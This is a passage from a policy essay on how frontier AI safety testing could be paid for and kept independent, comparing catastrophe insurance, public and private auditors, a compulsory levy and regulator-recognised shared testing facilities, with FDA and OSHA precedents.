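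Now suppose the law makes the developer insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer sets a premium that matches the risk. Better testing would cut the premium by $500 million, so the developer would gain from paying for the testing. But if the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same, and the developer will lose even the weak reason it had to be careful. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

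Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases in which an insurer's inspections and prices reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers have sometimes achieved this by enforcing safety codes, auditing their customers and paying for safety research. In other cases they have underpriced policies to win business, settled for superficial checks, or even encouraged customers to hide information that could hurt them in court.

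Trout expects the benefit to be greatest for catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers. Customers who suffer from a faulty product can go elsewhere, which already gives the company a reason to fix it, but a stranger who catches a pathogen made with the company's model can't apply that pressure. The industry's young companies may also be too optimistic about their own risks, and an insurer with money at stake would have good reason to correct that.

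This would not happen by itself, so Trout favours a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The law would forbid a developer to meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would then be grading and insuring itself. A mutual would be another form of pooling. Like the utilities' nuclear insurer, it would give competitors a direct reason to inspect one another, because each would help pay for the others' accidents.

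A mutual of six AI developers would face serious difficulties, though. One large accident could use up its money, and members might not have enough left to refill it. There is no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and a score on a virology test is hard to convert into a probability of an attack. A court might also be unable to trace a pathogen to a particular model. The insurer would then owe nothing, so it would have little reason to worry about that risk.

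The amount of cover is another problem. If the policy in the example paid for only the first $20 billion of damage and the developer's own assets covered the next $10 billion, testing would save the developer $150 million, which is still less than the testing costs. For testing to save as much as it costs, the policy would have to cover at least $30 billion. By comparison, American nuclear plants each carry about $500 million of private liability insurance.

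Brundage and colleagues, who include Trout, are more cautious about insurers than Trout's own article is. They think insurance is best suited to ordinary losses from using AI in business, less suited to the "fundamentally uncertain" risks of developing frontier models. Some insurers are already moving to exclude AI from their policies. The cautious view seems right for now. Insurers could soon push hospitals or banks to prefer audited models, which would help pay for testing, but nobody has shown that insurers can price the disasters for which Trout most wants insurance.

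### Which tests belong in public hands

Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems from other industries. They concluded that public bodies should take part directly when the danger is great, the information is sensitive and a company's safety claims are expensive to check. For AI, that meant dangerous-capability tests that need access to a model's inner workings. They thought private firms under public supervision could handle tests that need only ordinary access to the model, as well as audits of a company's management and security. They also warned that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this work.

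Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors most of the work, including tests that require deep access. They argue that governments struggle to hire the right people and keep up with the technology, and that letting one institution control all oversight is risky. They still want governments to license auditors, set minimum standards and punish negligence.

Events since 2024 support parts of both arguments. AISI's growth shows that a government can build a strong team when it pays for one. But private evaluators have also obtained the deep access that Stein and colleagues thought best suited to public bodies. The change of directors at CAISI is a reason not to rely on one agency. The case for public testing is strongest where the questions are secret, as with nuclear weapons.

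On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed compulsory testing by government agencies, by outside organisations that they license, or by both, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks. The government could block a model's release, or its training and internal use, but only through a defined process meant to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

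Anthropic's earlier framework, from June 2026, would have required large developers to hire at least one independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but if developers could still choose among the licensed ones and pay them directly, they could look for the most lenient. To prevent this, the government would also have to assign the evaluator or control the payments.

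### A compulsory levy spent by a public body

A levy would let companies pay for testing without controlling it. If six developers each spent an average of $15 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 percent on that spending would raise $90 million, roughly AISI's annual funding in 2025. A public body could spend this on its own laboratory, or pay outside evaluators a fixed fee and assign them to developers, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. No developer could then punish a harsh evaluator by cutting its budget.

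This arrangement would be more independent of companies and more securely funded than any option in the table. It would give the public body access to models only if the law also required companies to provide it, and politicians could still appoint a weak director.

Companies that pay a levy may also bargain over what they get for it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees toward the cost of reviewing their drugs, and the fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates goals with the industry, including how quickly it will finish reviews.

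The money did speed up drug approvals. Congress's auditor reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, which suggests that hurried reviewers made more mistakes. The FDA disputed the study's data.

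AI developers would want much shorter deadlines because they are in a hurry to release each model. A levy with no expiry date would give them less leverage. The public body could also begin testing while a model was still in training, which would save time without shortening the test.

### A shared facility whose results a regulator must accept

Under recognition, developers build and pay for the facility, and the government promises to accept its results. If a test costs $2 million per model and three governments each demand their own, a developer pays $6 million and may wait for three sets of testers. If all three accept the facility's results, it pays $2 million and waits once. That would give developers a lasting reason to fund the facility, which voluntary schemes often lack.

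The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires certain electrical and other equipment used in workplaces to have approval from a recognised laboratory. Its rules once named only UL and one other laboratory, but since 1988 any laboratory that meets the agency's standards has been able to apply for recognition. Manufacturers may pay for the tests, but the laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests. A facility that three AI developers owned and governed would fail that requirement, though it might pass if they gave up control and only continued to pay.

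The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill before Congress that would license private verifiers, would divide the work in a similar way. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praises the bill, traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and licensed private bodies work out how to meet them. Under the bill, CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with other agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Public officials would therefore make the decision that developers have the greatest stake in.

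A duty to accept results could be dangerous if it stopped the regulator from checking them. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a company certify too much of its own work. The regulator should be free to retest models and to act on other evidence. Suppose the facility tests 30 models a year and wrongly passes five. If the regulator retests three of the 30 at random, with a test that never misses, it has about a 43 percent chance of catching at least one mistake. Retesting six would raise the chance to about 70 percent, and choosing the most capable models instead of a random sample might raise it further.

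Recognition also requires tests that are good enough. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology criticised an OpenAI proposal for federal rules because it described the limits on state law in much more detail than the measurement methods and the institutions that would do the assessing. Most of those methods and institutions did not yet exist. A regulator could therefore recognise tests one at a time. A virology test that several laboratories had checked might qualify early, while tests for loss of control would have to wait because experts still don't agree how to measure it.
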